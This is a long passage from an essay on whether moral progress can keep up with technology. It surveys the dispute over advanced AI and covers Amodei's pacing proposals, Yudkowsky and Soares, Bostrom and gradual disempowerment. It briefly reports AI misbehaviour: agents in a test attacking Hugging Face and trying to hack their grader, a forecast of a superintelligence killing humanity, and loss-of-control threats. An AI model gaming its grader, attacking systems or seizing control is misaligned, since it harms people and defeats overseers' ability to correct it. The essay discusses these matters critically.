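Research on religion has been harder to replicate. In 2007 Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan asked people to unscramble sentences, which for some participants contained words such as "divine" and "God", and then gave them ten dollars to share with a stranger as they liked. In the first experiment, those who saw the religious words gave away $4.22 on average and the others $1.84. Charles Gomes and Michael McCullough repeated the experiment in 2015 with many more people and a plan registered in advance, and found no effect.

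Shariff and colleagues then combined 93 studies of religious reminders and concluded that the reminders make people more generous only if they are already religious. Michiel van Elk and colleagues replied that journals tend to publish positive results, and that whether any effect remains depends on which statistical correction one uses for this bias. Even if the effect is real, the reminders may improve behaviour for a few minutes by making people feel watched, without improving their character.

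The most striking result against religion did not hold up either. In 2015 Jean Decety and colleagues reported that, across six countries, children from religious homes shared fewer stickers than children from secular ones. Shariff and others found that the analysis had failed to separate the effect of religion from differences between the countries. Once they corrected the error, most of the effect vanished, and the journal retracted the paper in 2019.

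The best evidence for the providentialists comes from Pakistan, where the government used a lottery to decide which applicants could go to Mecca on the hajj. Because the selection was random, any later difference between winners and losers must come from the pilgrimage or from chance. David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer surveyed about 1,600 applicants several months after the 2006 hajj. The pilgrims had become more devout and more tolerant. They were more likely to believe in harmony between ethnic groups and between Muslim sects, thought better of other religions, and were more supportive of girls' education. The researchers attribute this mostly to meeting Muslims from all over the world, which is the effect Condorcet expected from trade. The survey measured only opinions, so we don't know from it whether the pilgrims treated their neighbours any differently.

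### Secular countries with little crime

Widespread faith does not seem necessary for decent conduct. Inglehart, who had linked tolerance to a secure childhood, reported in *Religion's Sudden Decline* (2021) that 43 of the 49 countries he studied became less religious between 2007 and 2019. He also found that the less religious countries tended to have less corruption and fewer murders.

Inglehart thought that security explains both trends, because people who feel safe have less need of religion and less reason to steal or take bribes. He did not think that religion causes crime. Honest government may also make people less religious, since those who can rely on the police and a pension have less need to pray for help. And people's behavior may still be shaped by beliefs their country has largely abandoned. Danes and Swedes rarely go to church now, but their ancestors spent centuries under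 a Lutheran Church that taught them to read and preached honesty and hard work.

Providentialists like this last explanation because it suggests that secular societies still depend on morals inherited from religion. If so, conduct should get worse as that influence fades. But Denmark is still among the least corrupt countries after several generations of nearly empty churches. This can't show that losing faith is harmless, but it counts against Berdyaev's belief that the spirit will fail without God.

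### Moral enhancement by medicine

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu accept the providentialists' diagnosis but propose medicine, rather than grace, as the remedy. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012) they argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those near them and about the near future, and they feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. These habits are badly suited to dealing with climate change, in which billions of people each contribute a little to a distant harm. Technology also makes it easier for a few people to kill a great many, and it is generally easier to do great harm than equally great good. Persson and Savulescu doubt that moral education can improve people's morals quickly enough. They think altruism and a sense of justice have a partly biological basis, so they want scientists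 to look for drugs or genetic methods that would strengthen these traits.

The existing candidates are not promising. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more willing to trust a stranger with money, but a large replication by Carolyn Declerck and colleagues in 2020 found no such effect overall. Carsten De Dreu's experiments suggested that oxytocin makes people favour their own group, which is the problem Persson and Savulescu want to solve.

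The philosopher John Harris thinks the project would be wrong even if it succeeded. In a 2011 article he cites Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made human beings able to stand but "free to fall". Harris argues that there is no virtue in doing right if a person could not have done wrong. He would rather improve people's reasoning, because strong feelings, even kind ones, can lead them to the wrong conclusion.

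Persson and Savulescu answer that a person who finds cruelty repulsive is no less free than one who enjoys it. They also imagine a "God Machine" that leaves people alone unless they form an intention to commit murder or another grave wrong, in which case it changes their minds without their noticing. They think the freedom people would lose is worth less than the lives the machine would save.

The reply works for a drug that only makes people more sympathetic, since they would still have to decide what to do. But such a drug would not stop the rare person who wants to kill millions. If one person in ten million had that wish, there would be 800 of them in a world of eight billion, and few would volunteer for treatment. Persson and Savulescu saw this problem in 2008, when they suggested that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, like schooling. A treatment mild enough to escape Harris's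 objection would therefore give little protection against mass murder, because a treatment strong enough to protect everyone would have to override people's choices. Somebody would also have to administer a treatment that strong, which brings back the trouble with Russell's physiologists.

### How long moral movements take

How long moral reform takes depends heavily on when one starts counting. About ninety years passed between the first Quaker objections to slavery and the expulsion of Quaker slaveholders. The London campaign took 20 years to end the British slave trade and another 31 to free the slaves in the British colonies, in 1838. Cuba did not enforce its ban on slave imports until 80 years after that campaign began. American women first demanded the vote at a convention in 1848 and won it nationally 72 years later, in 1920. Sugden's summary of Fogel puts the usual lag between a religious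 revival and political reform at 30 to 50 years. These examples include only movements that succeeded, so they make moral reform look faster and more certain than it is.

Change can come faster when people mainly need assurance that others will change with them. Chinese families had bound their daughters' feet for centuries because they feared that nobody would marry a girl with unbound feet. In the late nineteenth century, missionaries and Chinese reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Dingxian, a rural district south of Beijing, 99% of girls born before 1890 had bound feet, and by 1919 the practice had all but disappeared among the young. Slavery was harder to end because owners stood to lose a fortune whether or not their neighbours also freed their slaves.

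Weapons have sometimes developed much faster than any of these movements. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years later. Governments took another 18 years to agree on even a partial ban on nuclear tests, and did so only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had brought them close to war.

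## The three positions in the dispute over advanced AI

Some of the people who build AI now fear that it will arrive long before the laws to restrain it, as some weapons did. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei asked the companies with the most capable systems to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic, and he also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within ten years. He is hard to class as an optimist or a pessimist, so the discussion below starts with people who are easier to place.

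### Andreessen, Altman and Pinker

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who helped write the first popular web browser, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023, and it became the founding statement of people who want AI developed as fast as possible. Andreessen argues that nearly everything good comes from economic growth, and that growth in rich countries must now come from technology because their populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. In his view, markets pay inventors to solve problems, and AI should help them do it faster. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create. That figure is an average over past American inventions, and it doesn't show how the other 98% was divided among everyone else, which Acemoglu and Johnson would want to know.

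Prospect quotes Andreessen's conclusion that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Florman had made much the same complaint about people who refuse new technology, but Andreessen goes further and calls deaths from slowing AI a form of murder.

Andreessen doesn't expect machines to make anyone kinder. He borrows the economist David Friedman's remark that people do things for each other out of love, for money or because they are forced to, and that love doesn't scale. An economy of strangers therefore has to run on money, which works even if people are selfish. He does write that technology liberates the human spirit, but he means that people can choose between more ways of living as they get richer. So he accepts the welfare link and thinks that markets make the character link unnecessary. Like Spencer, he also believes that opponents can halt progress, and his manifesto lists the precautionary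 principle among its enemies. By 2025 he was advising President Trump on technology policy (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025, *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*), so the improvement he describes as automatic evidently depends partly on politics.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, set out his hopes for AI in several short essays. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024) he argued that people can do more than their ancestors because society has become cleverer, not because their genes have improved, and that AI will add to what society can do. In *Three Observations* (2025) he wrote that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. He expects cheaper AI to lower the price of many other things.

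In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman is a conditional optimist. He says engineers must first solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act reliably on what people want in the long term. Then superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, must become cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. His hopes are almost entirely about welfare. He admits that many rich people are miserable, and he expects people in the 2030s to love their families and swim in lakes much as they do now.

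Steven Pinker mostly argues against predictions of disaster. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) attacks "AI 2027", a forecast published in April 2025. In its worse ending, a superintelligent system gives people cures for most diseases and ends poverty, then kills them with biological weapons in mid-2030 because they are in its way. One of the forecasters, the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker remarks that 2027, which the forecasters had called the most likely year, was only about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because they meant the most likely year for AI to overtake human experts, and the killing in their story comes three years later.

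Pinker had already explained his doubts in *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that intelligence is the ability to reach goals, whatever they are. The wish to dominate, in his view, is a separate trait that humans evolved through natural selection, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. He also thought it absurd that a system could be clever enough to conquer the world but too stupid to understand what people had asked it to do.

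In remarks that appear in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that people who fear extinction rely on a series of dubious assumptions. This is a fair warning, but a risk that depends on many assumptions can still be large. If a disaster requires five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 33%, which is Alexander's upper figure.

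None of Pinker's objections implies that AI will improve anyone's morals. Someone could agree with him about extinction and still expect AI to make people lazier or crueller.

### Two complaints that need different remedies

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to give a powerful AI system the goals its makers intend. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and they can't see what drives produce those outputs. Evolution shaped humans in a similar way. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want things just as far from its makers' purpose, to have uses for the matter and energy that people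 live on, and to have no reason to spare people.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument hardly depends on anyone's character. Even saints would die if they built superintelligence by the same methods, so spiritual growth would help only if it persuaded people to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide treaty against building such systems. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also say that if a country built an illegal data centre and ignored every warning, other countries should be prepared to destroy the data centre. Both men are otherwise keen on technology, and Yudkowsky has long hoped that it will let people live far longer.

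Paul Kingsnorth would object to AI even if it did exactly what people asked. He is an English novelist and former environmental campaigner who joined the Orthodox Church in 2021. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he describes modern life as a single system of money, state power and technology, which he calls the Machine. It replaces what people have inherited with things they can control. He argues that older cultures rested on people, place, prayer and the past, and that the Machine offers science, the self, sex and the screen instead. He also wonders whether some spiritual power is using the builders of AI to enter the world.

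These complaints are very different. If engineers solved the alignment problem, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main objection, but Kingsnorth would have more to worry about, because people would hand over more of their lives to machines they could trust. If governments agreed to freeze AI at its present level, Yudkowsky and Soares would be relieved, but children would still grow up with the phones and chatbots that Kingsnorth dislikes.

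Their remedies differ in the same way. A government can control advanced chips without asking families to change how they live. Kingsnorth wants people to practise self-denial, either by strictly limiting the technology they use or by giving it up altogether. Readers can begin this on their own, but it would do nothing to stop a superintelligence built elsewhere.

Kingsnorth can probably also make readers feel the problem more easily. Prospect applies Anders's idea of the Promethean gap to AI, pointing out that people can picture a mushroom cloud or a hospital ward, but hear about loss of control over AI in terms of probabilities and model behaviour. The promised cures and abundance are much easier to imagine. Kingsnorth's readers don't need to imagine much, because they have already seen a family at dinner looking at separate screens.

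### Amodei's changing conditions

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagined AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies running at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what it could do in five to ten years.

He approached this as an economist would. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots achieves little once it runs out of planes. Similarly, more intelligence helps only until something else runs short, such as data, time for experiments, or people's willingness to change their habits. He thought biology would gain the most. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and thought many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria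 since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it.

He was less sure about poverty. He guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, but he called 20% annual growth in the developing world a dream scenario that would not happen by default. He also found "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace". Autocrats can use AI for propaganda and surveillance, and he recalled that people had expected trade to liberalise China. So he accepted a strong version of the welfare link but thought people would have to fight to reduce poverty and to advance democracy and peace.

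Yet the essay ends with something close to Condorcet's view. Amodei writes that simple intuitions about fairness and cooperation build on each other in a way that destructive impulses often don't. For example, people who believe children shouldn't die of preventable diseases can easily come to believe this about everyone's children. He thinks humanity was already moving towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency," and that AI could get it there sooner. This seems to contradict what he says about autocrats. The two passages are consistent only if good arguments win in the long run but the better-armed side can stop people hearing them. His plan roughly follows this reasoning, since he wants a coalition of democracies to gain the lead in AI first and thinks AI may then favour freedom everywhere.

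In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei raised the question that worried Bergson. He began with the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. He wrote that people are about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is deeply unclear whether their institutions "possess the maturity to wield it".

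Unlike Bergson, Amodei believes humanity already has enough nobility of spirit to prevail, and he looks for the missing maturity in engineering and law. Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry* quotes his remedies, which include better training, ways to examine what happens inside a model, public disclosure of worrying behaviour, and new rules for society. He also warned against "doomerism", the belief that disaster is inevitable, which he considered false and self-fulfilling. Barbour had said the same about Ellul's despair. At Davos that month, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind considered slowing down but said geopolitical rivals made it impossible.

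By June, Amodei was comparing the slowness of governments to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted qualified outsiders to test advanced models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook for the AI age*, he also wanted a government agency that could block or withdraw a model, as aviation regulators can with an aircraft.

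In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter on the same subject, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter begins by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better, but "that outcome is not guaranteed". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And during a test that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading their performance. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

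He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Studying them would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This reasoning fits Haldane's theory, which depends on people learning from early accidents that do little harm.

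Amodei was a conditional optimist about AI from 2024 to 2026. His hopes changed very little, but he attached more and more conditions to them. First democracies had to lead, then governments had to be able to block dangerous models, and finally the companies had to slow down. In September he still described AI as possibly the latest in a line of inventions that have "uplifted and ennobled humanity". His examples are medical. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would once have been untreatable. These examples show why he values progress, but they are much better evidence that inventions have uplifted humanity than that they have ennobled it.

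### The replies, and what has happened since

Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier". He said OpenAI would also take the first of Amodei's three steps, giving outside evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also supported Amodei. He doubted that research itself would slow but thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

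Amodei's other two steps were coordination between companies in democratic countries and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Both need political support. President Trump refused to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. It had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, as The Indian Express notes in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

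Trump's argument is more about competition than about whether AI improves human life. If the winner takes everything, each side has a reason to compete even if both think the technology is dangerous. His government still accepted some precautions. At the end of September, he and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the accord recommends steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

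Amodei published that second essay on 30 November. He wrote that stopping AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for laws based on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

1. Companies must assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or approved outsiders must test and audit models, and the authorities must be able to block those that are too dangerous.
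3. Independent evaluators must have access close to that of employees.
4. A company must wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
5. The more capable a model is, the higher the safety standards it must meet.

Anthropic also acted on its own. It moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027, and transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. It is also testing a 14-day wait before a new model can help improve the next one, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. The pretraining delay of about six weeks is also far shorter than the extra year or two he had said would make a large difference, though a company that delays alone risks losing its lead.

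Anthropic had not stopped competing either. In November it released two new leading models and went public, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported in *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay.

Critics attacked the second essay for different reasons. Congressman Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence permanently, thought slowing down was not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts, but never argues, that careful companies can make the risks very small. This claim matters because it separates Amodei from Yudkowsky and Soares. If careful engineering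 isn't enough, even a careful company that builds superintelligence will cause the disaster.

The political scientist Dave Karpf had raised a different objection in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agreed with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but asked why the company winning the race should decide how fast the race goes. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had mentioned the old hope that the arc of the moral universe bends towards justice. Karpf writes that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money", and that laws can change where the money is.

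### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, made a religious argument against restraint in four private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. The Washington Post and The Guardian obtained recordings. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a ruler who deceives the world before the end. Thiel asked how such a person could win power today, and drew on St Paul's warning that destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety". He suggested that the Antichrist would talk constantly about nuclear war, climate change and dangerous AI until frightened people accepted a world government to protect them. People in Newton's time might have expected the Antichrist to be a mad scientist, but Thiel expects an opponent of science, and he named Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples of the type.

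Even someone who doesn't believe in the Antichrist can take some of this seriously. A treaty on AI chips would need inspectors with access to data centres all over the world, and emergency powers often outlast the emergency. Even Russell, who wanted a world government, expected it to be harsh. But a treaty can restrict one technology without creating a world state, as the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests did. Thiel's fear of a power that can watch everyone also applies to companies, including his own, that analyse data for governments.

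The Pope wants almost the opposite policy from Thiel. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV warns against those who build for the sake of power, while Thiel warns against those who would stop them. Both are Christians who see technology as part of sacred history, so knowing that someone is a providentialist doesn't tell us whether they will support regulation.

It isn't clear that Thiel is a providentialist. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he said that transhumanists ask for too little, because Christianity promises to transform the soul as well as the body. That sounds like Bergson, but Thiel doesn't say that people must grow spiritually before they can safely use what they invent, and his practical advice is much the same as Andreessen's.

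### How well the labels fit

Surveys of researchers suggest that optimists and pessimists about AI agree on a good deal. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Many of them might count as pessimists on Königs's definition, which weighs how bad each outcome would be.

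Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that one group saw AI as a tool people can control, while another saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. This split resembles the disagreement between Pinker and Yudkowsky. Even so, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The sample was small, and experts who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to respond. Kingsnorth fits neither group, because he would see even a controllable AI as part of the Machine.

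Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and colleagues (2025) studied arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast. They used language models to break each argument into definitions, facts, causes and moral values, then looked for where speakers disagreed. On extinction, speakers disagreed mainly about whether designers can control a complex system or it will develop behaviour nobody planned. On jobs, they disagreed about whether the lessons of earlier technologies still apply. They hardly disagreed about moral values.

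This is good news for anyone who hopes evidence will settle the argument, but a technology podcast is unlikely to cover every kind of disagreement. Altman and Yudkowsky both want people to live long, healthy lives, and they disagree about how to achieve that. Kingsnorth and the Pope also question what a good life is, and more evidence about computers won't resolve that question. A study that leaves out people like them will make the dispute look more technical than it is.

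The three labels work worst for people who mainly care about who is in charge. Karpf is closest to Barbour's contextualists, since he doesn't think technology is good or bad by nature and isn't waiting for a spiritual revival. Brennan and colleagues are also closest to the contextualists. They warned in 2025 that AI companies might support a weak federal law to prevent states from passing stronger ones. Amodei partly addressed this concern in his November essay. He wrote that federal law should set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in many areas, and that a company that follows the rules should still have to pay for harm it causes through carelessness.

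## Does advanced AI break the historical pattern?

Optimists about AI often point out that people feared railways, vaccines and electric light, and that all three turned out well. Some other fears were justified. Hand-loom weavers lost their trade, and British wages lagged behind output for decades during Engels' pause. But later generations lived longer and were richer, and optimists see no reason why AI should turn out differently.

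Computer science is less help than one might expect in judging whether they are right, because knowing how present systems work reveals little about systems that nobody has built. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the dispute over whether AI will transform society at all mostly to different beliefs about how technology has changed in the past. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the AI boom, attributed his own fear of extinction to being "mildly depressed".

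The historical record matters, but it may be a poor guide to AI for three reasons. Past improvements may have been due to luck, AI may leave people with no work that anyone needs, and AI may develop faster than institutions can respond. Another difference might support the optimist's answer, because AI could advise people on how to live, which ploughs and steam engines could not do.

### Bostrom's urn

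Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to pulling balls out of an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than wisdom.

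Bostrom's main example is an atom bomb that anyone could make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the students it shut out would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then have destroyed cities, until governments banned glass and raided homes to find it.

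Simple arithmetic shows why past success may not be reassuring. Suppose each important invention has a 0.1% chance of ruining civilisation, independently of the others. The chance of surviving 1,000 inventions is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If 100 civilisations ran this risk, about 37 would survive, and their historians would all look back on 1,000 inventions without a catastrophe. If the risk per invention were one in a million, nearly all 100 would survive, and their historians would have the same clean record. Because historians exist only where civilisation survived, they can't easily tell from survival which risk they ran.

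Some philosophers think survival is still evidence. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. He could never have observed his own death, yet he would be right to suspect that they meant to miss. In the same way, our survival may suggest that inventing is fairly safe. But the evidence would be weak even for an observer on another planet, who could have seen us die out. If each invention carried a 0.3% risk, we would still get through 1,000 of them safely about one time in twenty, so 1,000 safe inventions are no reason to dismiss a risk of 0.1%.

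The historical record is more useful for judging the risk of disasters that leave survivors. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Most people would survive such an event and could record it, so survivorship bias can't explain why no invention has yet caused one worldwide. Near misses also leave a record, but people disagree about how to read it. Bostrom cites an estimate that the Cold War was more likely than not to lead to nuclear war between the superpowers, but scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the danger was always low.

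Whether new technology has usually turned out well also depends on whose history we consider. Bostrom notes that the ships and weapons that took Europeans overseas were arguably a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had not invented them.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that every invention carries the same independent risk. Some inventions, such as teabags and zip fasteners, could not have ended civilisation. Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 inventions carry a 10% risk each and the rest carry none. The chance of ruin is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, which is nearly the same as before, but the safe record of the other 990 is no evidence that those ten are safe. This weakens both the optimist's use of railways to show that AI will be safe and the case for slowing invention in general, since only the ten are dangerous. The risks may not be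 independent either, because people learn from accidents, and some inventions protect us from others, as vaccines protect us from plagues.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless people govern the world very differently. At present, police can't stop every determined individual, no authority can reliably settle conflicts between states, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. So whether a technology is a black ball depends partly on the society that invents it, and the hypothesis doesn't need fixed odds. Bostrom calls it an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, which seems right. However, his remedy for the worst cases is to watch everyone in real time, which would give governments the power that Thiel fears.

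Bostrom worries about an AI race in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to a more reckless competitor. Amodei calls for companies to slow down together so that none of them has to make this choice.

### When nobody needs people's work

A black ball could do its damage slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their society without a sudden takeover, even if engineers learned to make each AI system follow its designers' intentions.

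The argument starts from the idea that firms and governments have served people partly because they needed people's labour, money and cooperation. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. Firms have to please customers, most of whom have money because they work. Governments needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and obey the law without constant force. This need gives states a reason to build schools if they want skilled workers, and to grant political rights if they want a willing army. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

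If AI did most of the work, these reasons would weaken together. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would lose little revenue if its citizens were sick or poorly educated. Automated police would not refuse orders. Workers could still strike, but nobody would need to bargain with them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to an oil state, which can ignore most of its citizens because its income comes from oil, and can use that income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

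Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that lets AI decide, and governments face the same pressure from their rivals. Ellul made a similar argument about efficient methods in general. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies enriched by AI can use their money to influence the laws and opinions that might otherwise have restrained them.

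In the milder outcome they describe, people live comfortably but have little say in anything important. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many can't afford necessities even as the economy booms. The milder outcome is a problem for optimists because progress would still improve welfare, but people would lose the power to decide what progress was for.

But the argument overstates how much being useful protects people. American planters needed their slaves, and the cotton gin made them need more, but the slaves gained nothing from this demand. Being useful protects people only if they can refuse to work or fight. Societies also support many people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners. Pensioners are an imperfect counterexample, since they vote, their children love them, and today's workers expect to grow old, but these reasons for supporting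 them would still exist if nobody had a job.

People might also keep their influence by owning things, even if their work is no longer needed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the argument, points out that somebody will own the machines when wages disappear, and that the owners will by default be human. If AI systems did earn an income, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people. The notes also question why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let competition strip them of power when truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. They estimate that well-aligned AI leaving everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as a small group taking nearly all the power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but people outside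 the small group could still lose nearly all their power.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people probably could not keep living off their property by default in a competitive AI economy. British landlords are a partial precedent. They kept their land through the industrial revolution, but profits grew as a share of national income, mainly at the expense of the landlords' share.

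People with small savings may earn lower returns than people with large fortunes. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, apparently because they could hire better managers and invest in a wider range of assets. If large fortunes grew by 6% a year and small savings by 3%, the ratio between them would more than quadruple in fifty years. AI might narrow the gap in returns by giving everyone a good money manager, but that wouldn't help people who have nothing to invest.

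Governments could spread ownership by law. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) reviews proposals to give every citizen a stake in companies, or to set up a public fund that invests on everyone's behalf. Norway has saved its oil money in such a fund since the 1990s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. This suggests that a state with a large oil income need not neglect its people, although Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil.

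The order of events also matters in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It overstates the case by saying most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens are mostly well off by world standards, but they can't vote their rulers out. Their situation is closer to the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

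Kulveit and colleagues also answer that redistribution makes people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Shares in a citizen's own name might be harder to take away than a monthly benefit, but both depend on the law, which a government with an obedient automated army could change.

People who rely on voting must also answer *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), which calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democracies to control the power that technology companies are building with AI. It cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who thought the American constitution had put property out of the voters' reach. The argument is too sweeping. Parliament limited factory hours against the wishes of many mill owners, and American courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911 under an act of Congress. The mill owners, however, still needed their workers.

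The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that makes matters worse but none that corrects them, so the society they describe drifts into disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise for or against AI because of what they think is coming, and he thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from these reactions as well as from AI itself. The AI employees' letter and the bill to ban superintelligence suggest he is right that people act early.

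But people can resist and lose, as the weavers did when they petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage and it refused. Resistance presumably works best while employers still need workers and generals still need soldiers, so people who fear this future have a reason to secure shares, votes and legal rights now, before they know whether they will need them.

### Can institutions keep up?

Laws have often come decades after the inventions they regulate. A Volvo engineer designed the modern seat belt in 1959, but Britain did not make drivers wear one until 1983. The delay led to many deaths, but it did not make the problem harder to solve, because the cars of 1983 were much like those of 1959. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will change too quickly for this kind of late correction. They say society needs time to develop "antibodies" to new dangers, as it slowly did with spam and addictive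 social media, and that AI would bring subtler versions of all these dangers at once.

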